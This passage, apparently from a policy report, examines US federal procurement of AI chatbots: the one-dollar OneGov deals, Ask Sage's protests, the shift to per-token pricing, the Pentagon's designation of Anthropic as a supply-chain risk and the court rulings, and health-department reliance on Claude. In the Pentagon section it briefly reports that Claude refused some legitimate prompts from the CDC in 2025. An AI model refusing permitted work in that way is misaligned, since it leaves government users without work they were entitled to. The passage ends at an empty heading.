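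The rest is advice that the government "should" reduce the opportunity for buying-in by getting a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical. It can do this with a multiyear contract, or with priced options, which give the buyer the right to purchase more later at a price agreed now.

There have been two versions of the rule. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the regulation, posted its rewritten text in September 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text*, 2025). The law firm Schwabe (2025) found mainly minor updates in this part of the rewrite. Agencies follow the rewritten texts on an interim basis while the council puts the overhaul through formal rulemaking. The older text, *3.501-2 General* (2026), was still part of the codified regulation in March 2026. The provisions on what officials must and should do about buying-in are the same in both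 versions except for their cross-references.

A dollar for thousands of users is almost certainly below the cost of running the models, so the OneGov offers meet the first half of the definition. The second half is harder to prove. If OpenAI expected agencies to pay its normal commercial price after the trial, it expected a large increase, but not obviously an "artificially high" price. A company can profit from lock-in without charging more than the market rate, because its customers stay even when a rival offers something better.

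The mandatory duty may also have little effect on software purchases. Officials buying commercial software usually compare its price with other prices rather than doing a cost analysis, which examines what the supplier spends to provide the product. A contracting officer who never sees OpenAI's costs can't tell whether the price of next year's licence includes this year's losses.

The advice suits these deals well. GSA could have asked OpenAI and Anthropic for priced options for a second and third year, which would have been much like the binding post-promotion prices Tillipman proposes, but it announced none. The later deals were somewhat better. Perplexity said its agreement included long-term pricing commitments, according to Sharma, in *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI*. MeriTalk reported that GSA officials had said they were looking for ways, including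 longer agreements, to avoid "creep" in agencies' infrastructure after deals meant to bring short-term savings. An 18-month term gives an agency six more months to plan, but its staff also spend those months getting used to the product, and the agency will face the same problem later unless a price for the nineteenth month has been agreed.

### Ask Sage's protests

The main legal challenge came from Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI tools to government. On 15 August 2025 it filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and rules on complaints about federal contracts. It filed a third after the Google deal, as Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported. Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome, because few agencies will pay a small supplier for something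 they can get from OpenAI for a dollar. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer and knew how the government buys software.

Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports that Chaillan objected to the price because the government must pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or on the market. He accepted that it could negotiate volume discounts, but didn't accept that a dollar for unlimited users was a volume discount. This objection looks weak, because rules on reasonable prices exist mainly to stop the government from paying too much, and it would be odd to use them to make it pay more.

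His objection on competition was better. The deals set a price for one year "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Ask Sage argued that this risked locking agencies in and would hinder open competition later, when rivals would have to bid against a product that everyone in the agency already used. Tillipman had essentially the same concern, but Ask Sage presented it as a breach of competition law.

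On security, Ask Sage said that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without FedRAMP authorisation, and that agencies couldn't use it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. OpenAI wasn't on FedRAMP's list of authorised products at the time, but it has since obtained authorisation at the "Low" level, as FedScoop reported in early 2026. The protest against Anthropic relied instead on export controls for military technology. The general charge that these products weren't secure enough for government was less convincing against Anthropic, because GSA had said that Claude for Government supported work at FedRAMP's "High" level.

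Chaillan added that the dollar bought only the chat interface and that agencies would still have to pay regular fees for the secure models. He said the offer "can't be used in any meaningful way". The later orders suggest that agencies found some use for it. His claim is also slightly at odds with his warning about lock-in, since agencies are unlikely to become dependent on a product they can't use. The two complaints are consistent only if the dollar version serves as an advertisement for the paid one.

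Ask Sage also complained that GSA had gone through Carahsoft, even though OneGov was supposed to deal directly with software makers. The complaint was accurate, but departing from its own strategy doesn't necessarily mean GSA broke procurement law.

GAO did not rule on any of this. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), it dismissed the OpenAI protest on 18 December 2025 because GSA had only changed the price list of an existing Carahsoft contract in August 2025. GSA had added ChatGPT to that contract in June 2024. GAO reviews contract awards, but it generally leaves changes to an existing contract to the agency that manages it.

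An exception applies when a change is so large that it falls outside the scope of the original contract, since the agency would then normally have to hold a new competition. Ask Sage tried to use this exception after GSA had asked GAO to dismiss the protest. GAO replied that only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract can raise the point, and Ask Sage was neither. Carahsoft held the contract and resold the products of more than 300 companies, including Ask Sage. Competing with OpenAI on the same price list wasn't enough. GAO dismissed the protest against the Anthropic deal on the same day and for the same reasons, in a second decision also titled *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025).

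Chaillan said he was "disheartened" and accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes" to avoid competition, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). The decisions show only that Ask Sage couldn't challenge the prices at GAO, not that the prices were lawful. Other AI suppliers that sell through a reseller would face the same problem, even though they have the most to lose from a rival's one-dollar offer. A competing reseller might have a better claim to be heard, but it would probably rather sell the one-dollar licences itself.

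## The move from one-dollar prices to payment by use in 2026

Agencies stopped getting ChatGPT for a dollar at the end of September 2026, and Claude a month later. OpenAI had warned of this in August 2025, when, as FedScoop reported, it said that agencies would need a paid agreement after the first year or would lose access. Anthropic had promised only to work with the government on a price that balanced "accessibility with affordability". Both companies now charge agencies by the token, at a discount. Google, xAI and Perplexity were still selling for less than 50 cents per agency when GSA updated its price list on 25 November 2026:

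| Product | Price | Ends | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
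| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

OpenAI was the first to settle its new terms, which GSA announced on 10 September. They run for 27 months from 1 October, with no minimum order or spending commitment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.8 million a year in these fees, so where staff use ChatGPT only lightly, the waiver is probably worth more than the discount on tokens.

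The discount may not cover every way of buying. GSA says agencies can order through resellers and some cloud marketplaces as well as directly from OpenAI, but OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage". An agency that runs OpenAI's models inside another company's cloud would need to check which price it will pay.

Some agencies may have paid by use before October. Carahsoft, the reseller, offered packs of usage credits as an add-on to the one-dollar deal. The "unlimited" use of advanced models in the first 60 days was limited to 100 million units, and agencies that wanted more later could buy a pack.

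Anthropic changed the end date of its dollar offer several times. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) gave the date as 10 August in a May listing. By late August it was 30 September, and Will (2026) reported another extension two weeks before that date in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Carahsoft had told customers that their access would expire with the offer, so an agency without a new contract risked losing Claude.

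The replacement came on 27 October, four days before the last deadline. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40 percent discount, with no minimum spending, on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which lets an agency's own software use the model. Agencies that buy from Anthropic get the discount now, and those that buy through cloud providers should get it "in the coming months".

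The end date of Google's 47-cent offer changed three times. GSA's listing gave it as December 2026 in May but as September by August, and Google then extended the offer to 15 November. The offer lapsed, and two days later GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The same deal takes 20 percent off Google's cloud services, so an agency that pays almost nothing for Gemini may still pay Google for computing.

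All this made budgeting difficult. Agencies learned the terms for ChatGPT three weeks before the federal financial year began on 1 October, and the terms for Claude nearly four weeks after it began. In early September the Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, had asked the government to publish a list of expiry dates and expected price increases. Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026) reports the group's warning that federal use of AI could shrink, because agencies might drop useful tools they had not budgeted for.

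The group's members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, so it has an obvious interest in larger AI budgets. It also has an interest in its proposed remedy for lock-in, which is for agencies to buy from platforms that offer many models instead of from one developer after another. Such a platform would make it easier to replace Claude with another model, but the agency would depend on whoever runs the platform, quite possibly one of the group's members.

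### Other terms of the OpenAI agreement

GSA's press release leaves out some of the terms that might protect agencies. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), an article on an AI news site, compares the release with the summary on GSA's OneGov page. It finds that the summary also includes "most-favored pricing protections", a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on usage and savings, and a checkpoint after one year.

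A most-favoured pricing clause normally entitles a customer to the lowest price the seller offers comparable customers. If OpenAI sold tokens to a large bank at 60 percent off, GSA could perhaps demand the same discount. But a lot depends on who counts as comparable, which the summary doesn't define. The clause also would not stop OpenAI from raising its prices for everybody.

The usage reports might help GSA more. It should now be able to see which agencies use ChatGPT heavily before it negotiates the price for 2029, although it will be relying on OpenAI's count. OpenAI will have the same information because it must record each customer's use to bill for it, and this would include the FTC's use if the FTC were a customer. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models on what business customers type into ChatGPT Enterprise, but that promise doesn't cover billing records.

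The checkpoint's stated purpose is to "assess progress". It would matter a good deal if GSA could use it to reopen the price, but the summary mentions no such right. Anthropic's announcement mentions none of these three protections.

Both discounts end within weeks of the presidential inauguration in January 2029. A new administration might therefore have to negotiate the next prices almost as soon as it takes office, or the outgoing administration might already have negotiated them.

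### How switching costs give a supplier pricing power

Pricing power is the ability to charge more than a rival without losing the customer. An invented example with illustrative numbers shows how switching costs create it.

Suppose 10,000 employees of an agency use ChatGPT, and a rival offers an equally good product for $191 per user per year, the old price of ChatGPT Enterprise. The rival's product would cost the agency $1.91 million a year. Switching would add a one-time cost of $1 million for retraining, rewriting saved instructions, security checks and slower work while people adjust. The agency expects to keep the new product for two years, so it counts the switching cost as $500,000 a year.

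Leaving would therefore cost the agency $2.41 million a year, and OpenAI can charge anything up to that amount before leaving pays. This is $241 per user, or 26 percent more than the rival's price for a product that is no better. The general formula is:

highest price the incumbent can charge = rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ years of use)

OpenAI's ceiling depends heavily on how many years the agency can count on the rival's price. The ceiling would fall to $2.16 million if the agency could count on that price for four years, and rise to $2.91 million if it could count on it for only one. A rival that guarantees its price for longer therefore also protects agencies that stay with OpenAI, because their threat to leave is more credible.

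By this measure, Google's short extensions put little pressure on other suppliers. Three months of nearly free Gemini, before per-user pricing begins, would save the agency at most about $480,000 on a yearly bill of $1.91 million. That saving is less than half of what the agency would spend on switching suppliers.

If the agency's staff already use both products and its security officials have approved both, moving the rest of the work might cost only $200,000, or $100,000 a year. OpenAI's ceiling then drops from $2.41 million to $2.01 million, about 5 percent above the rival's price. NetChoice (2025), a technology trade group, uses roughly this reasoning to propose that agencies be required to use several suppliers, even if one gets only a small share of the work.

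A second supplier costs money too. At $191 each, licences for 1,000 of the 10,000 staff would come to $191,000 a year, and the agency would have to maintain two sets of instructions and connections. It would save money overall only if OpenAI would otherwise have used a good part of its extra $400,000 of pricing power. The 2026 terms make a second supplier more worthwhile, because an agency can have agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic without promising either any minimum spending.

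The $2.41 million is a ceiling, and OpenAI might well charge less to win over other agencies or stay on good terms with GSA. A rival can also pay for the agency's move. Microsoft did something similar in 2021 with its free consultants, and Anthropic is now starting a programme to help agencies use Claude. The assumed switching cost of $1 million is the weakest part of the example, since nobody has published a measurement of what it costs a federal agency to change chatbots. If the true cost were $100,000, the most OpenAI could add to its price would be less than 3 percent, and lock-in would hardly matter at this agency.

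### Why a percentage discount doesn't limit the bill

A 50 percent discount ties the government's price to the list price, which OpenAI sets and can change. The bill also depends on how many tokens an agency uses, and that number can grow very quickly once staff move from chatbots to agents.

Asking a chatbot to shorten a letter uses a few thousand tokens at most. An agent that checks a benefits claim might open the file, look up the rules, compare dates, draft a decision and check the draft. At each step the model usually has to reread its instructions and much of the earlier work, and the customer pays for that input every time. One such task can easily use hundreds of times as many tokens as one chatbot question.

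Neither company's announcement gives a price per token, and Bot Mutiny notes that GSA's documents don't identify the list price to which OpenAI's 50 percent discount applies. The next example therefore uses an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, averaged over text that the model reads and writes, or $5 after the discount. The agency again has 10,000 staff, who work 220 days a year.

| Use | Tokens per year | Yearly bill after 50% discount |
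|---|---|---|
| Everyone chats, using 25,000 tokens a day | 55 billion | $275,000 |
| Everyone chats, and 500 people also run agents that use 5 million tokens a day each | 605 billion | about $3.0 million |
| Same chats and agents, after the list price rises to $15 | 605 billion | about $4.5 million |

An agency whose staff only chat pays $27.50 per user, about a seventh of the old $191 licence, and nothing for employees who never open ChatGPT. Most agencies probably started out closer to this end of the table.

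When 5 percent of the staff start using agents, the bill grows elevenfold, and those 500 people account for about nine-tenths of it. The agency still gets half off every token after the list price goes up, but the increase costs it another $1.5 million. List prices can also fall. At $4 per million tokens, the chats and agents together would cost about $1.2 million. An agency can often save money by giving simple tasks to a cheaper model.

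Industry analysts have similar worries about costs for private companies. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that payment by use makes costs hard to predict because suppliers aren't open enough about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, wrote in August that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost, as the 500 agent users do in the example.

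The Gartner release that Wilkinson links to goes further, predicting that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. That would require far heavier use or far higher prices than in the example, where each agent user costs the agency about $5,500 a year. The forecast is also about programmers, who use more tokens than most civil servants.

An agency can avoid a surprise bill by setting a spending limit, as GSA advises, and OpenAI has promised usage estimates and spend controls. But the agency could then lose the service suddenly when it reaches the limit, which would be more disruptive the better the agents work. Federal agencies can't legally spend more than Congress has given them, so a benefits office that uses up its tokens in July would have to take money from something else or have its caseworkers go back to processing claims by hand until October.

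Small overseers are less exposed to token prices than large departments are. If CAISI, the federal testing centre, had 20 people running agents at the rate in the example, it would pay $110,000 a year, about 1 percent of its $10 million budget. Doubling the price would be a nuisance but would give a developer little influence over the centre's work.

### Were the critics right?

Critics of the dollar deals predicted that prices would rise once staff had got used to the products, and for ChatGPT and Claude they did. Agencies had little time to prepare because GSA hadn't secured later prices at the outset, although federal advice on buying-in recommends it. Agencies now also bear the financial risk of heavy use of the basic service, which fell mostly on the developer when they paid a flat dollar.

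Anthropic expects its discount to save the government $1 billion. If this is simply 40 percent of the list price, government customers would buy $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and pay $1.5 billion for it. This is only a rough inference, because Anthropic gives neither its method nor the period. Still, the estimate suggests that the company expects a great deal of paid use to follow from an offer that once cost a dollar.

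Still, a price rise isn't good evidence of lock-in. OpenAI could hardly have kept serving whole departments for a dollar a year, even if every agency had been able to leave immediately. A higher price for existing customers than for new ones would be evidence of lock-in.

The published terms so far show no sign that OpenAI is taking advantage of habits formed by federal staff. State and local governments, which were never eligible for the federal dollar offer, now get the same 50 percent discount as federal agencies whose staff have had a year to form habits. If OpenAI wanted to exploit those habits, it would presumably have offered the states a better deal. It might have held back because both prices are public and some states were already customers, but the equal discount still counts against the more pessimistic predictions.

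The terms of the deals also suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were not confident of keeping agencies as customers. They promised a discount for more than two years and asked for no minimum spending, probably because agencies could switch between their products or to Google's. However, competition protects only the agencies that make use of it, and the health department gave Anthropic an award without inviting other bids.

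Suppliers also show some signs of competing less on price than they did in 2025. Anthropic made its offer almost seven weeks after OpenAI, with a smaller discount. Its customers may be more attached to Claude, or it may have less computing power to spare. Price competition is hard to judge from the percentages alone, because 40 percent off a low list price can be a better deal than 50 percent off a high one.

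On balance, the critics were right that the low prices wouldn't last and that GSA should have settled the next prices earlier. Their more serious claim, that suppliers would be able to overcharge agencies that couldn't leave, has little support so far. But agencies have been paying by the token for only about two months, and a discount on an unstated price gives them little protection if list prices rise.

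### What agencies' bills would show

Agencies' bills would help to settle this if they separated price from quantity. An agency whose monthly bill doubles because its staff run twice as many agents may be getting its money's worth. But if its use hasn't changed, the supplier has raised its price, and one can then ask why the agency didn't leave.

The bills would also show how many agencies keep using the products now that they have to pay. Anthropic reports that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, and that use by federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. But Claude for Government cost a dollar for nearly all of that time, so we can't infer from the growth how much agencies would pay to keep it. A steep drop in use this winter would mean that many agencies could manage without Claude, or at least hadn't budgeted for it.

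If agencies keep using the products after the change, the reason will be as hard to identify as it was for the Microsoft renewals, because they may be satisfied or may find it too hard to switch. Finding agencies that tested a cheaper rival on their own work, found it just as good, and stayed anyway would suggest that switching is the obstacle. If the switching-cost argument is right, agencies with two suppliers should also move more of their work when one raises its price than similar agencies with only one.

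The reports that OpenAI must give GSA should contain some of the necessary data, including how much agencies use ChatGPT. If GSA published the data by agency, along with the price paid per million tokens, outsiders could check both the claimed savings and the critics' predictions well before the discounts end.

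## The 2026 order to remove Anthropic from federal agencies

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much power the government can have over an AI supplier, although the usual worry about cheap AI is that the supplier will gain power over the agencies that use it. On 27 February 2026, about six months after Anthropic first offered Claude to agencies for a dollar, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using it, and several complied within hours. A court has since blocked that order, but the Pentagon still excludes the company under a separate decision.

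### The two uses that Anthropic excluded

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. While these terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no security concern about the company before March 2026.

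In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", wording much like that in a contract clause GSA has drafted. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of it that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would not have reassured him. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

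Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, replied that no supplier could have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would understandably reject that. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

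The government's fear that Claude might refuse an order had some basis. Anthropic trains Claude to turn down certain requests, and in 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic then worked to fix. But the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

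On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February Amodei said he could not "in good conscience" agree.

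### Five weeks without Claude

Trump posted his order on social media about an hour before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase out Anthropic's products and told everyone else to stop using them immediately. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a ban that on its face covered work unrelated to defence.

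GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and suspended Claude on USAi, its shared platform for AI models. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The health department said it would disable its version and told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

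The Pentagon made its designation formal in two letters dated 3 March, each based on a different law. Michael was still negotiating the next day, when he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because challenges under one of the laws must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations, but left agencies free to change suppliers for ordinary reasons. The government appealed on 2 April, the day the injunction took effect. On 3 April GSA restored Anthropic to the schedule and to GSA's own chat tool, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Civilian agencies that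 obeyed the order immediately had therefore gone without Claude for about five weeks.

### Why the two courts disagreed

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
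| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency, for that agency's purchases |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | Information technology more generally |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
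| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful (Lin) | Designation upheld (D.C. Circuit) |

Lin read section 3252 as a defence against covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a product. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it produced no evidence that the company could access a model once the military had installed it. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. As Lin noted, many suppliers could try that, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

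The Pentagon's remaining claim was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into it and some of these had stopped government users' tasks. The majority didn't think bad intent was necessary. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something.

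Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable would become a security risk. CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. The reading seems very broad for AI, since every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

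The wording of the laws explains only part of the disagreement. Lin also had to judge a ban covering agencies with no military role, and a boycott by contractors that the government's own lawyers conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit judged only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, which looks much more like an ordinary customer's choice. The judges also weighed the interests differently. *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the appeals panel refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against the military's needs during a war.

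But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, which supports this view, but Lin's explanation better fits the scale of the response. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The refusal probably caused the break, while the criticism helps explain why the government went so far beyond ending a contract.

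The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and stop its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Other officials have been much friendlier. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", but a day later Michael posted that the company was "still a designated supply chain risk". FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) quotes Tillipman on the two statements: "It seems contradictory because it is." GSA also offers agencies a discount on a product that the Pentagon excludes.

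### What the removal says about lock-in

Civilian agencies dropped Claude over a weekend, which they could hardly have done if they had been unable to work without it. One company that had been using Claude for a Food and Drug Administration contract switched to a competing model. The quick removal is the best evidence so far against the simple version of the lock-in argument, in which a year of nearly free use makes a product impossible to remove.

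Still, the order was an unusual test, because the president made the decision and the agencies had to deal with the disruption. Their speed shows that they could obey, but it is little evidence of how much work they lost or whether they would have left voluntarily over a price increase.

The timing also made it easier for agencies to stop using Claude. Most agencies that had accepted the dollar offer had used Claude for six months at most, and they could still get ChatGPT or Gemini for a dollar or less. Lin found that several departments, including Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services, had taken only interim measures before the injunction. An office can put off some tasks for five weeks and do others by hand, but it would have more trouble if AI agents built on Claude had been processing its cases for three years.

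Some agencies were keen to buy Claude once they could, though no court had required them to. The Energy Department's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it, and the Federal Communications Commission placed orders in May and July. As with the Microsoft renewals, the reason could be habit or satisfaction, and Claude still cost only a dollar.

### Continued use by the military

The Pentagon had more difficulty ending its use of Anthropic's products. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months, and his department then gave its offices 180 days to remove them. His threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests he thought Claude would be hard to replace, even though he told Amodei he had many other suppliers. All this is in the court record, so it is firmer evidence of reliance than the press reports about Claude's use in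 Iran.

Anthropic's next model, Mythos, made it even harder to exclude the company. In April Anthropic announced that it would make the model available for defensive cybersecurity work, and it committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. The NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos that month, according to news reports that Lin cites. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose section 4713 designation was still in force. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

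These reports support the idea that officials will resist losing a product they value, even when their own department has condemned its maker. The NSA is also an overseer, because the June executive order has it judge how good models are at hacking. If the reports are right, it was already using a product from one of the companies it would have to assess.

That falls well short of showing that the NSA depends on Anthropic. The agency might have used Mythos to find flaws in government software even if it could have done the work more slowly with other tools. It would also have to examine such a model to judge its hacking ability, whether or not it wanted to use the model itself. And officials' enthusiasm for Mythos did not get the designation lifted. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

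### Criticism and lobbying

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its Pentagon agreement, which was worth up to $200 million. It estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, partly because defence contractors would stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had this effect before anyone had tested whether it was lawful, and the government's lawyers later told Lin that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

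Other developers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. Their employers may have been afraid to join them or may not have wanted to help a competitor.

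Anthropic kept speaking publicly and sued the government twice. In April the appeals judges observed that it hadn't shown that its speech had been chilled, citing Amodei's remark that Claude had reached second place in Apple's app store. But Anthropic can afford to fight the Pentagon because it has strong consumer sales and billions in revenue, while a smaller developer that depends on defence work might well accept the terms and say nothing.

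The D.C. Circuit's reasoning allows the Pentagon to exclude a company for its contract terms but not for its politics, so in principle developers are still free to campaign for regulation. But a company's contract terms and its politics are hard to separate. When Amodei explained publicly why Claude shouldn't run autonomous weapons, he was defending a contract term and also arguing about how governments should use AI. A developer that wants to avoid retaliation therefore has a reason not to defend such terms or argue about policy.

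The same pressure gives developers a reason to cultivate officials privately. Anthropic briefed senior people across several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company, and Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Suppliers normally do this, and testers need such briefings. But a company trying to recover federal sales is also building relationships with people who may decide how the government regulates it. The developer may then voice less criticism in public while talking more with officials.

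### Does mutual dependence protect oversight?

An optimist could argue that if developers want federal revenue as much as agencies want their models, neither side can push the other too far. Purchasing might also make up for weak legal powers. The federal testing centre can't delay a dangerous model, but the government could refuse to buy it, which would give the developer a strong reason to fix it.

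The Anthropic case supports the claim about leverage. Yet the Pentagon acted as a buyer that wanted fewer limits on a product, using its leverage to get rid of two restrictions that Anthropic had justified on safety grounds. According to the Northern District of California, the government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, its own negotiator, although Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

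Hegseth's supporters could fairly answer that democratic control of the military is a public interest too. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but they can't remove Amodei. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude to summarise documents.

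The military's reliance on Claude did not protect Anthropic either. It seems to have made Hegseth more willing to threaten to compel the company, which recovered its civilian business because a judge intervened. The government could put so much pressure on Anthropic partly because other developers were ready to supply it. If agencies had depended on Anthropic alone, a threat to drop it would have been less credible, even from an overseer trying to enforce a safety rule.

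The president and department heads control this leverage, while the FTC and the testing centre can't tell other agencies what to buy. Purchasing would strengthen oversight if, for example, agencies refused models that had failed the centre's tests. An administration that wants fewer restrictions can just as easily use purchasing to punish a developer for keeping them.

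## The health department's reliance on Claude

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got Claude through the one-dollar offer, then lost access to it for about five weeks. In October 2026, days before the one-dollar price expired, HHS announced a sole-source award (a contract without open competition) to Anthropic so that it could keep Claude. It argued that only Claude would meet its needs, although it had also given its staff ChatGPT and Gemini.

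HHS buys from frontier developers but doesn't oversee them, though its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. The case can therefore show a buyer's dependence on a developer, but not an overseer's.

### Two chatbots for every employee

HHS offered ChatGPT to all its staff in autumn 2025. Deputy secretary Jim O'Neill announced it by email, according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. The department added Claude in December, and O'Neill told staff to use either product or to "ask both and compare the responses", according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. He also promised "minimal restrictions on the types of information entered", so people could use both for real work.

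This was a sensible way to begin, since an employee who uses two products is less attached to either. But O'Neill left employees to compare the products themselves. Someone who finds Claude slightly better in the first week will probably stop opening ChatGPT, and won't notice if ChatGPT later becomes better.

The FDA had started earlier. In summer 2025 it launched Elsa, an AI assistant meant to speed up reviews of new products. It originally built Elsa on Claude, according to a Stat report cited in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting of Anthropic*. In March 2026 one FDA employee spoke of 18 months of work, which suggests it began around September 2024, almost a year before Anthropic offered Claude for a dollar. So the strongest reported attachment to Claude at HHS probably didn't begin with the promotional price.

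### What staff lost in March

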